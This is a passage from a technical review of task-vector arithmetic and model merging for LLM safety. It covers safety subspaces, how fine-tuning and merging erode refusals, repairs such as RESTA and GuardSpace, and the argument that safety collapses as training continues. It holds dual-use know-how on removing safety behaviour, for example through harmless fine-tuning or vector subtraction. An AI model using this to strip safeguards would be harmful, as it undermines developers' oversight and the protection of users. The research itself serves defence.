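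Ponkshe and colleagues tested deletion, while Zhou and colleagues tested addition. Both sets of results can be right, because moving along a direction can be useful even if that direction isn't exclusive to safety. But the results don't support Zhou and colleagues' description of the subspace as isolated from general abilities. They showed that one vector did little harm to other skills, but those skills may still use the same directions.

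The dispute matters more for methods that filter updates. For some updates, Safe LoRA keeps only the part along the alignment directions, and in Ponkshe and colleagues' tests that part was especially effective at making a model harmful. This supports the earlier suspicion that Safe LoRA works largely by making the fine-tuning updates smaller.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces. That overlap doesn't support their further conclusion that no linear method can separate the two. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activation (10, 1) and harmless ones (10, −1). The overlap between the two directions is 0.96 on their measure, where 1 means identical, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates the prompts perfectly. The refusal direction in SPECTRA comes from this kind of difference, taken between the average activations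 for harmful and harmless prompts.

Filtering can also work if it selects by input. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes GuardSpace, which restricts fine-tuning to changes that barely affect the model's activations on harmful prompts. The restriction lowered the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 52% to 3.6%, and accuracy on the new task was 28.0%, compared with 28.6% without it. Refusal is more like an ordinary task than malice is, because harmful requests are a recognisable class of inputs. Weight disentanglement may therefore apply to refusal, at least partly.

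In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used published methods to find the individual weights that matter most for safety, repeating each search with ten different sets of harmful questions. The number of weights found in all ten searches, divided by the number found in at least one, was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. This ratio fell when they excluded weights that also mattered for harmless questions, for example from 0.62 to 0.16 for one method on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

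Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region, but their measure is very strict because it counts only what appears in all ten results. Even if each search found a random 95% of a true safety region and nothing else, only about 60% of the region (0.95¹⁰) would appear in all ten. Random selections would almost never agree ten times, so the results suggest a common core with uncertain edges, much of which the model also uses for ordinary questions. Some of that sharing is unavoidable, since a model has to process the meaning of a request before it can classify it as harmful.

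Researchers may also be looking for a safety subspace in the wrong units. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that individual activations mix many concepts, and that a safety subspace is easier to find after a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has separated them. Its proof relies on assumptions about how models combine concepts, so it shows that the other methods could miss such a subspace but not that one exists.

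### What fine-tuning leaves in place

If fine-tuning destroyed a model's ability to recognise harmful requests, adding a small vector could hardly bring it back. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that the structures behind safety survive almost unchanged. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on everyday instructions, then shifted the weights of the original and fine-tuned models by small amounts in two directions, measuring the loss at each point of a 20-by-20 grid. From this they calculated how sharply the loss curved at each point. If r is the correlation between the two models' curvatures, their measure is

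structural difference = (1 − |r|) × 100%

The difference was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. Bach and colleagues also found that the two models' losses on individual texts had a correlation of 0.995 for harmful texts and 0.51 for general instructions. Five other models showed a similar contrast.

A simpler explanation for these figures is that the fine-tuning data consisted of everyday instructions, so fine-tuning would be expected to change the loss on everyday instructions more than on anything else. Showing that safety is special would require testing a third kind of text, such as poetry, that is neither harmful nor similar to the training data. The measure also ignores the overall size of the curvature, and because it uses the absolute value of r, it would show no difference even if every valley in the loss had become a hill. Finally, the loss on a harmful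 text measures how well the model predicts that text, not whether the model would refuse the request.

Better evidence comes from tests of refusal itself. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it refused every request in HEx-PHI. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, which raised the attack success rate to 59.6%. When they made each answer begin with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry", the rate dropped to 2.1%. This shows that the model could still refuse once it had started to. It doesn't prove that the model still distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones, because a fixed phrase could make it refuse both.

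The researchers also converted the model's activations at each layer into predictions of the next word. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for words that begin a helpful answer now grew earlier and ended up stronger. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts the link between recognizing harm and refusing. That would explain why as few as ten safety examples restored the model's refusals.

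They also copied the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This adds little evidence about where the damage is, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore the preference wherever the damage was. Chhabra and colleagues, who studied a medical version of Llama-2, traced most of the weakening to signals from earlier layers. The two teams used different models and different fine-tuning, so the damage may occur in different places.

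Guo and colleagues also found that safety depends on fewer directions than general knowledge does. They measured how sensitive the model's outputs were to small weight changes, and the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. This difference may reflect the answers more than how safety works, because refusals tend to use the same few words whatever the request, while answers to science questions vary. Still, a behaviour that begins with nearly the same words every time is a good candidate for a small edit, which may partly explain why low-rank safety vectors work as well as they do.

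## When does the arithmetic fail?

Weight arithmetic fails outright when a vector comes from a model with different starting weights. Even with shared starting weights, it becomes unreliable when the combined change is too large and, in some experiments, when the models were trained with reinforcement learning. A repair that works at first may wear off if training continues. Earlier sections described failures of particular methods, such as trait vectors that ruined maths ability and merges that passed on misalignment. Several studies from 2026 look for more general conditions for failure.

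### When two vectors interact

Two task vectors interact if their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured this with logits, the scores that a language model gives to each possible next token and then converts into probabilities. For a given prompt, let ℓ₀ be the base model's logits, and let ℓ_A and ℓ_B be the logits after adding one vector or the other. If the effects simply add, the merged model's logits should be

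ℓ_add = ℓ_A + ℓ_B − ℓ₀

Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and the base model's logit for "Sure" is higher by 1. Adding a code vector alone raises this lead to 3, and adding a safety vector alone lowers it to −2. If the two changes simply add, the merged model's lead will be 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, and each word will be equally likely. If the lead is actually 2, the merged model will begin with "Sure" 88% of the time, so the vectors have interacted.

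To compare the two sets of probabilities, Zhu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance that is zero when the sets are identical. They then computed

interaction ratio = (average distance from merged model to prediction) / (average distance from merged model to base model)

The averages cover 60 prompts of one kind and 36 combinations of scaling coefficients between 0.2 and 1.2. A high ratio means that much of the merge's effect on the model could not be predicted from the vectors separately. The disentanglement error, by contrast, counts any changed answer on another task's inputs, even if the effects add perfectly.

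The researchers trained LoRAs for maths, code, general instructions and safe answers on Qwen2.5-1.5B, three times each, and scaled the vectors to the same size. On code prompts, the interaction ratio was 8.5% for code plus safety and 2.5% for code plus maths. On maths prompts, the ratios for the same pairs were 3.0% and 2.9%. The safety vector therefore combined with code noticeably worse than the maths vector did only when the prompts were about code.

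The comparison was repeated on smaller and larger models, on a Llama model, and with full fine-tuning. The table shows the gap between the two pairs in percentage points.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B, full fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
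| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | – | – |

The gap on code and instruction prompts appeared in all three training runs of every setting. It was largest in the 7B model, so extra capacity doesn't seem to remove it.

Before training LoRAs for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues also predicted that each would interact strongly with safety or instructions and weakly with maths. Comparing each of the four "high" pairs with each of the two "low" pairs gave eight comparisons. All eight came out as predicted when the researchers averaged over six kinds of prompt.

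The eight correct predictions are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the pairs share vectors. The design allowed only 12 sets of predictions, so a random choice had a 1 in 12 chance of being the best one. In the closest comparison, the ratio was 9.4% for safety plus summarisation and 8.5% for maths plus summarisation. Only four of the eight comparisons went the predicted way on code prompts alone, and only three did on maths prompts. The predictions still did better than summaries of the weights, which failed to predict how the new pairs would interact.

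### The format of the prompt

The largest change came from altering the prompt format while keeping the same questions. On 60 public coding problems, the gap between the two pairs was 6.9 points. The gap fell to 0.3 when the researchers put the same problems into the Alpaca template, a standard layout with an instruction and a space for the response, which had been used to train the LoRAs. The researchers expected the same fall with Qwen's own chat template, which was not used to train the LoRAs, but the gap was 12.5 points.

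Benchmarks often use the format a model was trained on, so they could miss an interaction that appears in other formats. Tests that run the model's code were also inconclusive. On one set of programming problems, the interaction, measured by the share of problems solved, was 4.1 points larger for code plus safety, but the 95% interval ran from −2.4 to 12.6. On another set, the difference was close to zero.

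A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), explains the fall and makes it look less alarming. It found that the vectors' ordinary effects are about 13 times larger in the Alpaca template, because that is where the vectors learned their behaviour, while the interaction itself doesn't shrink. An interaction of 0.002 is 8% of a total change of 0.025 but only 0.6% of a change of 0.32. A developer whose users always write in the trained format could reasonably care more about the 0.6%.

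The low ratio in the trained format also depended on merging only two vectors. With six, it rose from 0.003 to 0.82. A developer may therefore learn little about a larger merge from a test that finds two vectors compatible.

### Whether interaction causes the damage

A merge can fail even when the task vectors' effects add exactly. If a code vector raises the logit of the correct token in a coding problem by 2 and a maths vector lowers it by 3, the merged model will be worse at that problem than the base model, even though the interaction ratio would be zero.

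Zhu tested which kind of failure occurs in practice by removing the interaction from merged models while they ran. This takes four versions of the model: the base, one with each vector alone, and one with both. At a given layer, let their activations be h₀, h_A, h_B and h_AB. The interaction is

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀

and subtracting I from the merged model's activations leaves exactly the sum of the separate effects.

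When Zhu removed the interaction at an early layer, the later layers rebuilt it almost completely. Removing it near the output worked but didn't repair merges whose performance had collapsed. The coding score stayed exactly the same in the smaller model, and at most 4% of the lost performance came back in the 7B model. Removing the interaction at every token didn't help either.

Most of the damage in these merges therefore came from the vectors' individual effects, which were harmful at the coefficients used even when they added correctly. As noted earlier, one skill can damage another even in a linear network. The size of the edit is thus a more obvious thing to adjust than the conflict between vectors, and changing the coefficient did change performance in Zhu's experiments.

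Another result from Zhu and colleagues suggests that vectors can interact without conflicting. The least additive pair they measured was two code vectors from separate training runs, with a ratio of 9.3% on code prompts, compared with at most 0.5% for a random vector of the same size. Two vectors for the same skill hardly conflict, but adding both pushes the model twice as far in a similar direction, and its response may level off.

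Zhu found that comparing the merged model's internal activations with those of the specialist models was more useful than the interaction ratio for choosing between merging methods. On the 7B model, this comparison ranked four methods in the same order as their results on maths and coding tests. The interaction ratio barely differed between the methods when Zhu measured them all against the same prediction. In the smaller model, computing the ratio the usual way gave the highest value to TIES, the method that performed best.

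Neither study shows what happens to refusals. Their "safety" vector comes from training on safe answers, and the main measurements cover only the first token of a reply. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the merged models complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

### Merging models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the vectors in earlier sections came from training on example answers or preference pairs. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code, and the model gets a reward if the answer passes.

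In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged three published models of this kind in pairs and found that they combined badly. Different developers had trained the three models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model scored 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH, the harder test. Each cell below gives the GSM8K score and then the MATH score. The last row shows two models trained on example answers.

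| Pair | First model | Second model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | SAR-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR models 1 and 2 | 87.3 / 72.5 | 90.8 / 80.1 | 82.4 / 63.0 | 78.7 / 54.3 | 86.6 / 70.8 |
| RLVR models 1 and 3 | 87.3 / 72.5 | 84.2 / 77.6 | 83.0 / 63.3 | 80.6 / 66.0 | 87.3 / 68.5 |
| RLVR models 2 and 3 | 90.8 / 80.1 | 84.2 / 77.6 | 78.4 / 60.8 | 78.1 / 46.7 | 83.6 / 68.6 |
| Supervised models | 86.8 / 71.5 | 86.2 / 45.5 | 94.2 / 71.9 | 92.0 / 71.3 | – |

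Every merge of RLVR models using the five existing methods tested scored below the base model on both tests. By contrast, merging the two supervised models produced a merged model that scored higher than either of them on GSM8K.

When a weight has moved in opposite directions in two models, Wu and colleagues' own method, SAR-Merging, keeps the change from the model whose answers are more sensitive to that weight. It then drops some of the smaller changes at random and rescales, much as DARE does. This recovered most of the loss, but the merged models still scored below the base model on MATH.

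Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the sparsity and direction of the updates. RLVR left between 47% and 86% of the weights essentially unchanged, while supervised training changed nearly all the weights in most models. The updates of different RLVR models were also nearly orthogonal. They conclude that RLVR teaches each model a different narrow shortcut, and that averaging two models breaks both shortcuts.

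Near-orthogonality can't by itself explain why vectors add badly, because Ilharco and colleagues took it as a reason why they add well. Direct conflict between weight updates doesn't account for the losses either. In one pair of 1.5B models, the two updates had opposite signs at only 0.56% of the weights, yet the plain average scored 7 points below the models' mean on GSM8K and 11 points below on MATH.

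The contrast with supervised training is also less clear in the 1.5B models. Averaging two supervised models gave 45.3% on MATH, below the 49.0% mean of their individual scores, while all the RLVR merges stayed well above the base model's 33.9%.

Answer formatting may be part of the problem. One of the 1.5B models, trained for coding, scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to find the model's answer. Models from different developers may expect different prompts and write their answers differently. Cohere found that even small formatting differences between its expert models could spoil a merge. A comparison of downloaded models can't separate the effect of such differences from the effect of reinforcement learning.

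### A merge that kept up with joint training

In a second experiment, a single researcher trained all the models in the same way. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used AppWorld, a test in which a model completes everyday digital tasks in simulated apps and hidden checks decide whether it succeeded. Starting from Qwen3-8B, McClendon trained one LoRA on the easiest tasks, one on medium-difficulty tasks and one on both together, then merged the first two.

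| Qwen3-8B | Tasks completed, out of 168 | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.6% | – |
| Trained on easy tasks | 12.5% | 0.38 |
| Trained on medium tasks | 13.7% | 0.52 |
| Trained on both | 16.1% | 0.54 |
| Merged with TIES | 14.3% | 0.45 |
| Merged with RAM+ | 15.5% | 0.46 |

RAM+ averages the changes to weights that training altered in both models and slightly enlarges the changes to weights altered in only one. Its merged model completed 26 tasks and the jointly trained model completed 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

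This tie is weak evidence that merging matches joint training, because the test couldn't distinguish any of the trained models from one another on completed tasks. Even the model trained only on medium tasks tied with joint training. On a finer measure, the share of checks passed, the merged models did significantly worse than joint training and scored close to the average of the two specialists. McClendon warns against reading much into this, since each model came from a single training run and the two measures rank the models differently.

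Even so, a merged model that scores the average of its two specialists does much better than one that falls below the base model. Differences between the two studies could explain this gap. McClendon used the same data format, training recipe and LoRA settings for both specialists, and trained them for only about ten rounds on tasks from one benchmark. Wu and colleagues merged finished models from separate projects.

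McClendon's vectors were also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity between 0.06 and 0.10, so near-orthogonality doesn't distinguish the merges that worked from those that failed. To check that the low similarity wasn't just a product of the LoRA format, McClendon compared random LoRAs of the same shape, which had a similarity below 0.0001, and two checkpoints from the same run, which had about 0.8. The similarity between the specialists had also grown during training, so they had learned a little in common.

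The most likely interpretation is that reinforcement learning doesn't rule out merging, but that merging independently trained models is risky. To test this, researchers would need to train pairs of models on the same tasks, with and without reinforcement learning, and merge each pair. Neither study merged or subtracted an alignment trait learned through reinforcement learning.

### Vectors from a different base model

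Task vectors from one base model are generally useless in another, because separately trained models arrange their units in different orders. Another way to see the problem is through distance. Song and Zheng give a bound on the harm from averaging two trained models:

loss of the average − average of the losses ≤ (K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here K limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the harm that the bound allows. The bound is tight for fine-tuned versions of one model because they are close together, but separately trained models can be so far apart that the bound guarantees nothing.

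One remedy is to reorder the units of one network to match those of the other before combining them. This requires a suitable match for every unit, and the averaged network can still produce activations of the wrong size, which then need correcting.

Park and Cho copied task vectors without any such correction between image–text models that had the same architecture but different pre-training. Accuracy on the first of the two tasks they added was 56.73% before the edit and 56.71% after it. When the vectors came from the same model, the same kind of edit raised accuracy from 58.7% to 78.5%.

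Their own method, Platonic Task Arithmetic, avoids copying weights and works as follows:

1. Collect about 30 unlabelled images per class and write a prompt for each class name. Measure how similar the source model considers each image and prompt, before and after fine-tuning.
2. Record the changes in a table U, with a row for each image and a column for each prompt. The table has the same shape for every model.
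3. In the receiving model, let F hold the images' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) and G the prompts' embeddings. Find a matrix A that makes FAᵀGᵀ as close to U as possible, with a penalty that keeps A small.
4. Replace the model's last weight matrix W with (I + αA)W, where α is the scaling coefficient and I is the identity matrix.

If fine-tuning raised the similarity between a photograph of a stop sign and the words "stop sign" from 0.20 to 0.30, the cell of U for that pair contains 0.10. The edit is then meant to produce the same rise in the receiving model, regardless of that model's weights. To combine two tasks, one adds their A matrices.

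The method assumes that fine-tuning has similar effects in different models, which is only partly true. Tables for the same task from two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for tables for two different tasks from one model. Park and Cho estimate that the part specific to each model is about as large as the part the models share.

The table shows results averaged over six model families and eight tasks. The first edit added two tasks from two other models to the receiving model, and the last edit subtracted one task from it. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are the control tasks.

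| | Target tasks | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.0% / 61.0% | 75.8% | 72.3% |
| Two tasks added, from other models | 79.1% / 72.6% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| Two tasks added, from the model's own records | 83.6% / 76.7% | 75.1% | 71.4% |
| One task subtracted, from another model | 25.8% | 71.3% | 65.7% |

Accuracy on the control tasks drops more than in the best edits within a single model, especially for subtraction. Park and Cho reduced the drop by training a LoRA to reproduce the table U instead of solving for A. This kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the original when adding tasks, but it took about ten minutes of computation for each pair and produced nothing reusable in other combinations.

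Transfer also failed for some tasks. In recognizing car models and scenes, even the receiving model's own records added only about two points, and records from other models added nothing. Analogies did not transfer either.

This method would be difficult to extend to an alignment trait because it needs class names, and a model's malice or honesty doesn't consist of matching inputs to a list of labels. One could record changes in the probabilities of chosen answers instead, but the method also depends on editing a final layer whose output is compared directly with the prompts. For now, a developer with a new base model will usually have to train a new safety vector for it.

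### When training continues

A repair made at one point in training may stop working later, because further training changes both the weights and how safety depends on them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for why this could happen even if the new training seems unrelated to safety.

They start from the idea that a model's safety is sensitive to only a few directions in its weights. For a small change Δθ from the aligned model, they approximate the loss of safety by

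loss of safety ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers on safety examples react to movement in each direction. If fine-tuning moves the weights at right angles to the sensitive directions, the loss is close to zero.

The first training step may well do that, but the gradient changes as the weights move. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and let H be the matrix that describes how the gradient changes. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by about

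Δθ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

Even if g has no component along the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. Movement along those directions then grows with t², and the loss of safety grows with t⁴ because it depends on the square of that movement.

An example with two weights shows how fine-tuning on maths can damage safety even if it doesn't move the safety weight at first. Let m be a weight for maths and s a weight for safety, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −m + 0.2ms. At the start, changing s doesn't change the loss, so training moves only m. After time t, m is about t, so the slope of the loss along s is about 0.2t. Training therefore pushes s down, and it reaches about −0.1t² by time t. If the damage to safety is 50s², it is about 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2, so doubling the training time makes the damage about 16 times as large.

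A developer who checks only the first step would see no danger. Springer and colleagues conclude that blocking the sensitive directions once, at the start, gives only temporary protection, and that developers need to keep recalculating these directions during training.

The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because it describes ordinary training, in which nothing blocks the sensitive directions. In the example, a rule that cancelled every change to s would keep the damage at zero throughout training. Such a rule could fail only if the sensitive directions themselves moved, and the paper treats that movement as a small correction near the starting point. GuardSpace, which restricts training in roughly this way, preserved most refusals in its own tests.

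The theorem also assumes that Hg has a substantial component along the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues could not measure this component in a language model because doing so takes too much computation. Their main experiments don't test the fourth-power rule. Instead, they fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and measured how much each total weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions.

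With full fine-tuning, harmful datasets generally produced more overlap than harmless ones, but overlap did not reliably predict harmfulness. Training on 100 maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, not far below the 3.98 from openly harmful examples, even though the paper reports much lower overlap for harmless data. With LoRA, which many of the repairs in earlier sections use, overlap did not clearly track harmfulness. Llama's score was 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after training on two of the harmless datasets, so the loss of safety isn't inevitable in practice.

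The starting idea is also disputed. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading directions of alignment training were not specific to safety, though changing a direction can affect safety even if that direction also affects other behavior. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues look for the cause of the collapse in the training data instead, particularly in how similar the fine-tuning examples are to the alignment examples.

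For weight arithmetic, the argument applies mainly to vectors that developers add before more training. The clearest case is LoX, which strengthens a model's alignment before release, and its protection disappeared in some runs with a higher learning rate. That fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, since a higher learning rate moves the weights further in every direction. RESTA repairs a model after fine-tuning, so the weights move away from the repair only if someone trains the model again. The developer would then have to repeat the safety tests and perhaps choose a new coefficient, because the old one was fitted to damage that has since changed.

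Nothing in the arithmetic depends on whether a trait is desirable, so the subtraction that removes toxicity can also remove safety.
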